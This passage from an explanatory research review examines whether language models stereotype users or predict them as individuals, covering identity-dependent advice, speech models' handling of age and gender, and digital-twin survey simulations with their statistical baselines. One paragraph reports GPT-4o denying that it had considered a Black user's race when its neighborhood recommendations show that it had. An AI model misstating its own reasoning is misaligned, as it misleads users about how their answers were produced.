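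In the same series of experiments, the answers of three small open models changed much more. Steering these models toward "high socioeconomic status" raised their salary recommendations by 141%. Steering is a far stronger intervention than mentioning Aspen, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with the larger models having learned in later training when to leave the user's class out of an answer.

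### Speech models that seem fair

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (October 2026) provides larger and more careful evidence on eight models that take spoken input. A voice reveals age and gender without the speaker mentioning either, so researchers can keep the words the same and change only the speaker. The study measured separately whether each model recognized the speaker's group, used the group when asked to, and stereotyped when not asked to use the group.

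On average, the models recognized 95% of women and 83% of men by voice. But when told to choose the product that suited the speaker's gender, such as a men's or a women's razor, they were right for only 66% of women and 51% of men, compared with about 50% for guessing. They rarely made a mistake when the prompt stated the gender in writing, but often failed to use it when they had to detect it from the voice.

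The researchers tested for stereotyping by having the models choose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of what the speaker said. A model that favored neither would choose the stereotypical one half the time. The table gives results for elderly speakers.

| Model | Elderly speakers recognized | Stereotypical choices, voice only | Stereotypical choices, age stated |
|---|---|---|---|
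| MOSS-Audio | 96% | 60% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88% | 53% | 85% |
| Voxtral | 13% | 49% | 76% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0% | 44% | 54% |

Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral appeared equally fair when they had only the speaker's voice. Voxtral usually failed to identify the speaker as old, so it had little basis for stereotyping. Qwen3-Omni could identify the speaker as old, but the voice had little effect on its choices. When the prompt stated the speaker's age, both models chose the stereotype most of the time, while Audio Flamingo 3 stayed close to balanced.

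A model that produces a fair result can therefore still apply a stereotype when it gets the label in a more usable form. These models don't seem to have had a rule protecting elderly speakers, since such a rule should have worked at least as well when the age was written down. Their results were fair because they failed to recognize the speakers' age or to use it.

### Advice that changes with the user

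Larger studies of text models show that users' identities do affect advice, often by small amounts. Kearney and colleagues took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, added the same question to the end of each, and compared the answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B across groups. The salary questions specified the same job, location, education and experience for every user, but both models recommended lower starting salaries to users who weren't White. Llama 3 recommended more for women than for men, and older users got lower figures than younger ones. The largest average difference was just over $400.

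Other kinds of advice changed more often. Llama 3's answers showed statistically significant differences between Black and White users on almost half of the medical questions, which asked whether a symptom called for a doctor. A doctor had checked that the right answer didn't depend on the user's group. But the researchers had chosen the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, and with thousands of conversations even a tiny difference is statistically significant. For these yes-or-no questions, the average shifts they plot by gender and ethnicity are mostly around 0.1 or less in log-odds. A shift of 0.1 would move the probability of an answer from 50% to about 52.5%.

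The conversations also differed in topic, and some users may have stated their identity outright, so the effect isn't due to writing style alone. The qualifications or symptoms in the question should have determined the answer, yet something about the earlier conversation still influenced it. Gemini's similar advice to its two users is consistent with the small salary differences, but the medical results show that high stakes alone don't stop a model from changing its answer based on who is asking.

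Recommendations depend more on identity. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven models 120,000 requests for universities or neighborhoods. In some requests, the user stated their race and asked the model to keep it in mind. In others, the user mentioned something people associate with a racial group, or wrote in a dialect. The researchers then looked up what share of each recommended place's residents or students belonged to the user's group.

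When users gave no sign of their race, the neighborhoods GPT-4o recommended were 12% Black on average. When a Black user's race came up, the average was 36% if the model later acknowledged considering it and 16% if the model denied doing so. The denials were therefore not quite accurate, although the remaining effect was small. Recommendations for White users hardly changed when their race came up, because the models' default suggestions were already similar. Dialect alone had little effect, while mentioning an activity or organization stereotypically associated with a race consistently had some.

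The variety of a model's recommendations reveals more about whether it models individuals than whether the recommendations change when a user states her race, since someone who asks a model to keep her race in mind presumably wants it to matter. When Black users stated their race, Llama 3.1 70B suggested neighborhoods that contained only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities in the study, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro's suggestions contained over half. The requests also included budgets and personal preferences, so a model that took each user's details into account should have suggested a wide range of neighborhoods. Llama's narrow range looks more like a lookup of the best-known Black neighborhoods.

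### What equal answers leave open

Gemini's nearly identical salary advice doesn't show that it modeled its two users as individuals, because a rule against using class would produce the same advice. Gemini may also have stereotypes about class that its salary advice didn't reveal. The speech models looked fair until they received a written label, and GPT-5.6 Luna's answers to the affirmative action questions depended on whether it had first judged group membership relevant.

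A better test would ask a question where the inferred attribute should matter, then add a fact that makes it irrelevant. Suppose both of Gemini's users ask which laptop to buy. An equal-treatment rule would give them the same list, while stereotype lookup and individualized modeling would both suggest cheaper laptops to the user who works double shifts. She then mentions that her employer will pay up to $3,000 for the laptop. Stereotype lookup by class would still suggest a cheap one. An individualized model would suggest better laptops, then return to cheaper options when she asks about a phone she has to pay for herself.

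## Scores that a group average cannot pass

A rule of equal treatment can keep a model's advice fair, but it doesn't help the model predict how two particular people will answer a survey. Researchers test such predictions by describing a real person to a model, having it answer as that person, and comparing its answers with the person's own. They call this simulated respondent a digital twin. Most studies report how close the twin's answers are on average, and a twin can score well on that measure by giving the average human answer every time.

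### Two ways to score 90%

Suppose Ana and Ben answer two questions on a scale from 0 to 100. One predictor assigns both of them the item mean, the average human answer to each question. A second predictor exaggerates the differences between them.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's answers | 90 | 10 | |
| Ben's answers | 70 | 30 | |
| Item means, for both | 80 | 20 | 90% |
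| Second predictor, for Ana | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Second predictor, for Ben | 60 | 40 | 90% |

Accuracy here is 100 minus the average gap between prediction and answer. Both predictors are always off by 10 points, so both score 90, although only the second can distinguish Ana from Ben. Correlating each person's predicted and actual answers across questions doesn't separate the predictors either, because predicting each question's average answer can already produce a high correlation.

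Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, split each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The person signal is how far someone's answers lie, on average, above or below the item means. The person-by-item signal is the stable part that remains for a particular question, such as an unusual fondness for jazz. Noise is whatever changes when the same person answers again. If Ana generally answers 3 points above other people, her 90 might consist of an item mean of 80, a person signal of 3, a person-by-item signal of 9 and noise of −2. A group average can supply the part of each signal that members of the group share.

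To measure how well a model distinguishes people, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from both answers and predictions, then square the correlation between the remainders across all people and questions:

de-meaned R² = correlation(answer − item mean, prediction − item mean)²

Ana's and Ben's remainders are 10, −10, −10 and 10. The second predictor's remainders are 20, −20, −20 and 20, so its de-meaned R² is 100% even though it doubles every difference. The first predictor's remainders are all zero, so no correlation can be computed for it.

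### How much of a person the models recovered

Ahn and colleagues scored predictions from four sources: the survey dataset *Twin-2K-500*, a mega-study in which digital twins predicted answers to new experiments, a US election survey (ANES), and a collection of social science experiments (SocSci210). The item means in the comparison come from other participants' answers.

| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item means' accuracy | De-meaned R² |
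|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| *Twin-2K-500* | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the models' predictions in all four cases. This comparison slightly favors the average, because the models had not seen other people's answers to the same questions and had to guess the averages. But the low de-meaned R² shows that the models also had trouble predicting how people differed from one another.

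If people's departures from the average were mostly noise, no model could predict their answers much better than the average does. Participants in *Twin-2K-500* answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the noise can be estimated. Of the variance in their deviations from the item means, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% was noise. Most of the stable part, 54.8 percentage points, reflected how individuals responded to particular questions (person-by-item signal), while only 6.4 points reflected a general tendency to answer high or low (person signal).

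GPT-4.1 mini recovered about 10% of the person-by-item signal, while participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Earlier answers can't reach 100% because they also contain noise. Answers to individual questions contain 54.8 points of signal and about 37.5 points of noise, so their expected recovery is 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5), or 59%.

The models used the descriptions they received. When Ahn and colleagues assigned each mega-study participant the predictions made for someone else, de-meaned R² fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04% across 10,000 reshuffles. But the descriptions included demographics, so a model that only looked up stereotypes would also score lower after reshuffling.

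With demographics alone, GPT-4.1 recovered 3.1 of an estimated 47.8 points of person-by-item signal in the mega-study. Adding the participant's full record, with personality measures, cognitive tests and economic preferences, raised this to only 4.3 points. Most of what the model recovered was therefore already available from demographic labels.

The records contained more information than the language models extracted from them. A ridge regression, a simple statistical model, reached a de-meaned R² of 9.0% in the mega-study and 15.4% on *Twin-2K-500*. It had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers how the records relate to each answer. Still, 15.4% is only a quarter of the 61.2% that is stable, so much of the person-by-item signal may not be in the records.

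GPT-4.1 mini recovered 13.4 points of person-by-item signal on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 questions from other tasks. People's answers contained about as much of this signal in both sets. Political attitudes often correlate with demographic traits, so the better result on policies doesn't favor individualized modeling over stereotype lookup.

Fine-tuning on human answers made recovery worse. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1 recovered 4.3 points of person-by-item signal before it was fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers and 1.7 points afterward. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the added variation didn't correspond to the right people. On *Twin-2K-500*, fine-tuning reduced GPT-4.1 mini's recovery from 5.7 points to 0.5. On SocSci210, one fine-tuned model had a de-meaned R² of 7.6% on the studies used to train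 it. On new studies, its R² was 0.7%, compared with 1.8% for an untuned GPT-4o mini.

### A literal lookup table

A model could beat the item means and still be doing stereotype lookup, because item means ignore groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* therefore compares four models with a demographic lookup table. Its entries come from half of the respondents to the US General Social Survey. For each test respondent, the table returns the most common answer among people with the same degree, race, sex and political views. If fewer than 20 people match, it uses only degree and race, and if that still leaves too few, it returns the most common answer overall. The table for the World Values Survey starts by matching on country, education and age group.

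On the US questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The models, told to give a single answer, were right 49.6% to 58.7% of the time. On the World Values Survey, the table scored 38.8% and the models only 17.0% to 24.9%. But most of those questions use ten-point scales, and an answer one point off counts as wrong. Measured by distance, the best model was only slightly worse than the table, off by 1.83 points on average compared with 1.74.

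The models received only demographic labels, so no score in this experiment could have shown individualized modeling. Their scores show that they were no better at lookup than a table of real frequencies. A logistic regression on all the labels reached 62.2% on the US questions, so group membership can predict more than the table does. To show that a model goes beyond groups, researchers would have to give it individual facts and show that it beats the best predictor that uses only group membership. Losing to that predictor wouldn't prove stereotype lookup, because a model can use individual facts and still misjudge the group averages.

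A method can do well on some group comparisons without any data from the group. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small open models (7 and 8 billion parameters) simulate respondents from 30 European Social Survey countries. Adding the country's name to a short demographic description raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Adding more details about the respondent brought no consistent improvement, and the models could barely distinguish individuals within a country. An average of neighboring countries, calculated without a language model, was closer to the real country levels than any version of the simulation. These results fit lookup by a single label, the country, at least in models of this size.

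### Measuring closeness to the group

In their World Values Survey study, Zhong and colleagues measure a homogenization rate, which is how often a model's answers are closer to the group median than the person's own answers are. People's answers score about 50%, and a model that always returned the group median would score close to 100%. The table shows the results for models given a demographic profile. The last two columns compare the models with people, where 1 means equal.

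| Model | Homogenization rate | Attributes passing the permutation test | Spread within groups | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83% | 6 of 6 | 0.57 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 6 of 6 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 6 of 6 | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 3 of 6 | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| QwQ 32B | 67% | 6 of 6 | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% | 6 of 6 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
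| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 1 of 6 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

For the permutation test, the researchers shuffled people's group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate after each shuffle. They did this separately for six attributes, including age, education and occupation. A model passes if the real labels give a higher rate than 95% of the shuffles.

This test checks whether a model gives everyone similar, middling answers that happen to lie near every group's median. Qwen2.5 7B had a fairly high rate but passed for only three attributes, so its closeness to the groups may come largely from such answers. The five models that passed for every attribute were responding to people's actual groups.

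However, a predictor that made perfect use of a profile would also pass. The test shows that a model used the demographic information it was given, but not whether it relied on that information too heavily. It also can't show whether the model would have ignored facts about the individual, because the profiles contained none.

Zhong and colleagues argue that the models gain accuracy by stereotyping, but they measure accuracy as the correlation between a person's real and predicted answers across all 55 questions. A model can score high on this measure by predicting each question's average answer for everyone. Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.60 without any information about the person, and the best model with a profile reached 0.62. In the mega-study data, where Ahn and colleagues calculated a similar correlation, predicting the average answers scored 0.42 on average, while GPT-4.1 with full descriptions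 scored 0.35. Without a baseline that predicts the average answers, it's unclear how much of the accuracy in the World Values Survey study comes from information about the person.

Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered every model's homogenization rate, but not always gradually. GPT-5.1's rate was 85% after one turn of a career conversation, 81% after three and 24% after five. Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop to individual content that builds up as the user says more. But GPT-5 had invented that content, so the later turns added no facts about the real person's values. Something like the dilution effect in human judges could explain the drop just as well.

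The researchers also used 80 real conversations from a collection called PRISM, which avoids the problem of invented users. Three out of four models gave answers further from the group averages after a conversation than after a profile. But the researchers measured only the distance from the group, so the answers may have moved away from it without coming any closer to the user.

In another test, adding statements about a person's own values to the profile raised GPT-5.1's rate from 81% to 93%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the statements acted as further cues to the group. But the statements came from the person's survey answers, so they may instead have corrected errors that had put the model's answers far from both the person's and the group's. Either way, a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the model had less information about the individual.

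### Why good predictions vary less than people

A description of a person never determines all of their answers. As *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proves, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average answer of everyone who fits the description. These averages leave out the differences among people who share a description, so they vary less than people's answers do. If R² is the share of variance that the best predictions explain, then

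spread of best predictions / spread of human answers = √R²

where spread is the standard deviation. Predictions that explain 25% of the variance should have half the human spread. This applies to an individualized model as well as to stereotype lookup, because the description can contain any facts at all. *Regressive Judgment* makes the same point about human judges, whose judgments must lie closer to the average whenever they correlate imperfectly with what they are based on. Compressed answers alone therefore don't prove stereotyping.

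The same objection applies to the homogenization rate, which would be very high for an ideal guesser given only a demographic profile. Llama 3.1 8B had by far the lowest rate of the seven models, but it was also the least accurate when given a profile.

Differences between groups are better evidence. An ideal guesser would keep the groups' averages as far apart as they really are, so its value in the last column of the table would be about 1. GPT-5.1 is close, at 0.95, but Qwen2.5 72B exaggerates the differences by almost half. The two models have nearly the same homogenization rate and the same spread within groups, so neither measure can be used to detect Qwen's exaggeration.

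### Narrower than people but still too wide

The formula can also be used to check the predictions that Ahn and colleagues analyzed. They report the spread of each model's predictions as a share of the human spread. The last column below is the square root of the de-meaned R², which is roughly what this share should have been, given how well the predictions distinguished people.

| Data | Actual share of human spread | Share justified by accuracy |
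|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| *Twin-2K-500* | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| ANES | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| SocSci210 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

The comparison is approximate, because the first column is a median across questions and the second comes from pooled data, but the gaps are large. The models' answers varied no more than people's in any of the four datasets, but they varied about 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as their accuracy justified. In the mega-study, when GPT-4.1 predicted a 30-point difference between two people, the real difference was typically about 10 points (0.21 / 0.63 × 30).

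People make this mistake too. Kahneman and Tversky found in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people's numerical predictions are about as extreme as the impressions they are based on, even when those impressions are a poor guide. These models also should have kept their predictions closer to the average.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured compression and exaggeration separately. They described 14,000 real Europeans to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, using 31 attributes, and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with those of the people described. For each question, they calculated

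persona-driven variance = R² × variance of the answers / variance of the human answers

where R² is the share of variance that a regression on the 31 attributes explains. The result is 0.192 for people. If a model simply gave the typical answer for each description, its figure would be about the same. Gemini's was 0.617 and GPT-5-mini's was 0.468, although the total variance of their answers was only 87% and 62% of the human figure. The models' answers were both compressed and exaggerated.

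Shrinkage can't explain the exaggeration, because it would have made these figures smaller. A regression may miss some of what the attributes reveal, but it would have to miss more than half to account for the gap. The models were also inaccurate about individuals. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for a description, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. Giving the estimated typical answer every time would have raised the correlation with the person's answer to about 0.44.

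But the models used facts about the individual as well as demographic stereotypes. The descriptions included each person's ratings of 21 personal values, such as following traditions or caring for nature. These ratings accounted for over half of the predictable variance in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third in people's. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. When Suchecki and Florès hid the most influential attribute from GPT-5-mini, the next one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. The model seems to treat a single stated value as a sign of the person's type, much as the models simulating Lithuanian employees treated the relevance of a change at work to the person.

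Part of the exaggeration may come from the answer format. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement. A model that always names the most likely answer would have everyone in the first group agree and everyone in the second disagree, turning a gap of 10 points into one of 100, even if its estimates of both percentages were exact. Asking for a probability for each answer avoids this problem. It also lets the model express the variety within a group, which removes the reason to compress it. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still exaggerated group differences in this format. On both surveys, group membership explained about 10 percentage points more of the variation in the model's answers than in people's answers in the median case.

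Simulated answers can also be unrealistic without being too alike. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compared whole sets of answers from six models with those of real respondents. Three of the models gave sets that were too similar to one another. On a US election survey, the other three tended to give combinations of answers outside the range found among real people, so more variety would not have made their answers more realistic.

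### Checks that separate lookup from individual prediction

Accuracy is easier to interpret when a study also reports how simpler predictors do on the same people. The table shows what three idealized predictors would score on checks that require only people's answers, except for the last row, which also requires a second round of answers. The first predictor gives everyone the mean answer to each item, the second gives each person the exact average for their demographic group, and the third also makes good use of facts about the individual.

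| Check | Item means | Group averages | Individualized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with item means | Equal | Higher | Higher |
| Accuracy compared with a demographic baseline | Lower | Equal | Higher |
| Correlation between people's real and predicted answers, question by question | None | Limited by how much groups differ | Higher |
| Reshuffling predictions among all participants | No effect | Removes the correlation | Removes the correlation |
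| Reshuffling predictions within groups | No effect | No effect | Lowers the correlation |
| Share of stable variance explained | None | The part that groups share | Up to all of it |

The correlation has to be calculated separately for each question, so that differences between the questions' average answers can't raise it. In the mega-study, it averaged about 0.2. A demographic baseline should use every group label that the model receives, because otherwise the model could beat it by looking up the average for a narrower group.

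Retest consistency, or how well people reproduce their own earlier answers, sets the ceiling in the last row. For de-meaned R² on *Twin-2K-500*, that ceiling is 61.2%, so the model's 5.3% is about 9% of it. Dividing ordinary accuracy by retest accuracy gives much higher scores. On the same dataset, GPT-4.1 mini reached 89.0% by this measure, but item means reached 92.6%. Park and colleagues (2024) reported 85% for agents built from interviews, without an item-mean comparison.

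Ahn and colleagues reshuffled the mega-study predictions among all participants in each study. They could reuse the same predictions and swap them only between people of the same age group, sex and education. If de-meaned R² stayed near 4.4%, the model would have learned little about these people beyond those three labels. If R² fell close to zero, the predictions would depend on more specific information, though that could still be a finer group label such as occupation.

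## Simulating particular people from demographics, surveys and interviews

A digital twin can differ from the group average in the same way the real person does only if its description of that person contains more than group labels. To measure how much the extra information helps, researchers have built several twins of the same person from different inputs and scored each one against that person's actual answers.

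### From a few labels to a two-hour interview

The earliest simulated respondents were built only from demographic labels. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions assembled from the demographics of real survey respondents, and compared the simulated answers with those of real subgroups. A description might introduce the speaker as a 50-year-old white man who is conservative and strongly Republican. Two people with the same labels get the same description, so at best the method is an accurate lookup of group opinion.

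*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used much richer inputs. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, starting with their life story and moving on to family, neighborhood and views on social issues. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants also answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), took a Big Five personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, and comparing their two sets of responses gives the retest consistency.

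The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. Each simulation is a single prompt containing one participant's material, up to four questions, and an instruction to answer as that person would. The material omits the participant's answers to those questions and, for personality questions, every answer about the same trait. The study also excludes 27 GSS questions that the interviewer had asked in nearly the same words, which leaves 150.

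| What the model received | GSS answers matched | Personality error (1–5 scale) | Game error (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five demographic labels | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| *Most common or average answer for everyone* | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
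| *The same people two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Twins built from demographic labels, including party and ideology, barely beat a rule that gives everyone the sample's most common answer. Adding the interview raised their score on the General Social Survey by 9 points. Interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic twins and people's consistency in their own answers.

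The self-written paragraphs didn't help with the GSS, although they contained individual facts. In one, a 20-year-old New Yorker mentions loving sports, travel and new restaurants. Such facts are probably of little use in predicting anyone's view of gun permits or the courts.

The 85% often quoted for this study comes from the 2024 version, which used GPT-4o, and is accuracy divided by retest consistency. On that scale, always guessing the most common answer would score about 75% (59.3 / 79.5). Scored the same way as the current twins, the GPT-4o twins matched 56.2% of GSS answers when built from demographics and 68.3% when built from interviews and surveys. Claude Opus 5.5 raised both figures by about 4 points, so the advantage of interviews and surveys over demographics hardly changed.

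### Why the interviews help

Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and judge whether each stated or implied the person's answer to each GSS question. The transcripts stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions and stated or implied it for 41.4%. One participant had been on disability for about 17 years, which settles whether they have a supervisor at work. Another distrusted banks and preferred credit unions. A third was very liberal on almost everything, and Claude inferred their position on the death penalty from that.

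These inferences differ in how specific they are to the person. The death penalty answer is based on a political label, and any other strong liberal would get the same answer. The answer about a supervisor also relies on a category, people who can't work, but few further facts about the person would change it. The remark about banks comes close to stating the person's own attitude.

The interviews covered about 70% of the questions about facts and self-descriptions, but only about 25% of those about political, social and moral attitudes. Twins built from interviews did better than twins built from surveys on facts and self-descriptions, but worse on attitudes.

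The interview twins were 5 points more accurate than the demographic twins even on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied. This could reflect a subtler understanding of the person. But the interviews also reveal religion, education and occupation, which the five labels left out, so lookup by finer groups could explain some of the difference.

The way people talked added little to the twins' accuracy. Twins that received only a bullet-point summary of the interview matched 68.7% of the answers. With a random 80% of each interview deleted, the twins still matched 67.1%, keeping about three-quarters of the advantage over demographics. Only about 1,300 words per person remained, though they came from all parts of the interview.

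### Whether the answers follow the person or the label

Park and colleagues also checked whether each twin's answers were closer to the person's or to the demographic twin's. The twins with interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the demographic twin 69%. The twins with the interview alone were slightly closer to the demographic twin, agreeing with it 72% of the time and with the person 69%.

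The cases where the two kinds of twin disagreed are more informative. When twins with interviews, survey answers or both gave a different answer from the demographic twin, they matched the person 59% to 64% of the time, while the demographic twin matched 24% to 27% of the time. The extra facts therefore usually improved the answer when they changed it, which lookup by the five labels can't explain. Twins with only the self-written paragraph did no better than the demographic twin when the two disagreed (39% against 42%).

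### What training adds

Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. Given interviews and survey answers, it matched 75.2% of GSS answers, up from 69.0% before training. Given only demographics, it matched 62.2% after the same training.

Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning made twins worse at predicting how individuals differ. In their mega-study data, the training used participants' earlier answers to different questions, whereas Park's model learned from about 840 other people's answers to each question it later predicted. A decision-tree program that also learned from other people's answers to the same questions, but had no interviews, scored 72.6%, almost the same as the prompted twins with both inputs.

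Richer inputs and training also made the simulated sample more realistic as a whole. The table shows six of the study's eight measures.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | Fine-tuned on both | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Spread of answers compared with people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
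| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects compared with people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Excess of self-interested play in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.013 |

Across all eight measures, the interview and survey twins closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between the demographic twins and people, and the fine-tuned model closed 69.3%. The simulated answers still varied less than people's, but this may not be a fault, because good predictions vary less than people do. The decision-tree program's predictions had a spread of 0.85. The fine-tuned model's figure for experimental effects looks better than it is, because the model had trained on other people's responses to the same five experiments and still predicted no effect in one of them.

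The demographic twins' single answers also don't show everything the model can infer about groups. For 200 participants, the researchers instead asked Claude for the probability of each possible answer. Given only demographics, Claude produced almost perfectly calibrated probabilities, so answers to which it gave a 30% chance occurred about 30% of the time. But these probabilities captured little about individuals. Their error was only 3% lower than that of forecasts using the sample's real distribution of answers to each question, compared with 28% lower when Claude also had the interview and survey answers.

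### Where a life story doesn't help

Richer inputs did not make predictions more accurate for the economic games, in which participants decided how much money to share, entrust to a stranger or contribute to a group. No transcript stated how the person would play, and the labeling model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases.

The richer twins were slightly better at ranking people. Within each game, the correlation between real and simulated choices averaged 0.04 with demographics and 0.11 with interviews, compared with 0.44 between people's original choices and their choices on a retest. A realistic overall rate can hide poor individual predictions. In the prisoner's dilemma, 64% of people cooperated, compared with 98% of the demographic twins and 70% of the twins with both inputs. For the twins with both inputs, the correlation between people's choices and their twins' was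 only 0.04.

### Nineteen studies with a worse result

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins on questions further from the information the models had about each person. It used the *Twin-2K-500* dataset, whose participants spent an average of 145 minutes answering 500 questions. Of these, 279 came from personality tests, 85 measured cognitive ability and 14 were about demographics.

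Peng and colleagues invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms or willingness to share a news article. Ahn and colleagues later split the predictions from this mega-study into item means and individual signals. Accuracy again depends on the average gap between predicted and real answers, and a perfect score is 1. The correlation compares people's answers with their twins' answers, separately for each outcome.

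| What GPT-4.1 received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| *Random answers* | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlation is above zero even without personal information because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. Adding the full record to the demographics did not significantly change accuracy, but it made the twins somewhat better at ranking people. The improvement in ranking was large for a few outcomes. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

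The full-record twins' answers were also closer to those of the demographic twins than to people's. The average gaps were 0.132 and 0.252 of the scale. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence of stereotyping, but careful prediction can produce the same pattern. Suppose demographics explain 5% of the variation in people's answers and the full record explains 15%. In standard deviations, the typical gap between the best predictions from the record and

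- the best predictions from demographics is √(0.15 − 0.05) = 0.32
- people's real answers is √(1 − 0.15) = 0.92

Even ideal twins would thus be much closer to the demographic twins than to people. This comparison is very hard to pass when the record is only weakly informative, so the positive result for Park's most detailed twins is stronger evidence than the negative result for Peng's.

Other evidence does show that Peng's twins left individual information unused. Ahn and colleagues found that a simple regression trained on other participants explained about twice as much of the individual variation as the twins did, using the same records. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation for any setup was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

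### Why the two studies disagree

The headline scores are not comparable. Random answers score 35% on Park's measure and 63% on Peng's, so 72.8% in one study and 74.8% in the other are very different improvements over chance. The studies also calculate their best-known correlations differently. Park and colleagues calculated their 0.86 for personality across the five traits within each person, which inflates it. When they compared different people on the same trait, as Peng and colleagues do for each outcome, the interview twins' correlation was 0.56.

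The baselines also differ. Peng's demographic twins had 14 labels, including religion, income and education, while Park's had five, so richer inputs could add more in Park's study.

These differences don't explain the whole disagreement. In Park's study, the richest twins' answers to GSS questions with ordered options had a correlation of 0.64 with people's own answers. The method estimates the correlation between the attitudes underlying the answers, which is usually higher than the correlation between the answers themselves. But the gap between 0.64 and 0.197 is probably too large for the method alone to explain.

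The most likely remaining cause is how closely the inputs relate to the questions. Park's survey twins predicted one GSS answer from the person's other GSS answers. For example, the inputs for predicting someone's view of premarital sex in general might include that person's view of sex between young teenagers. In a test with GPT-4o and 100 participants, removing the whole block of related questions lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 60.2%. GPT-4o's demographic twins scored 56.2% in the full sample, so related questions accounted for roughly half the advantage of the survey answers. Peng's twins, by contrast, had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms from personality and cognitive tests.

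Park's results vary in the same way. The interviews that worked well for the GSS gave a correlation of only 0.11 in the economic games, lower than Peng's average. People's choices in the games are less stable than their survey answers, but correcting for this raised the correlation to only 0.19.

A study of a Dutch survey panel, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), fits this explanation. It used people's answers to one-off surveys on various topics before 2023 to predict their later answers on core subjects such as health, work and politics. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the later answers. It matched 50.7% when given 34 background variables, and 53.1% when also given a summary of the person's earlier answers and the ones most relevant to the question. Adding the earlier answers produced similarly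 small gains in two other models. Predictions were least accurate for questions where people's answers varied a lot and for people with unusual patterns of answers.

Jia and colleagues also grouped the real respondents by how similar their answers were, did the same for the twins, and compared the two groupings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and input scored 0.011 or less, and the other scored 0.133. The twins' answers had become more like the population's, but the twins did not reproduce which respondents were similar to each other.

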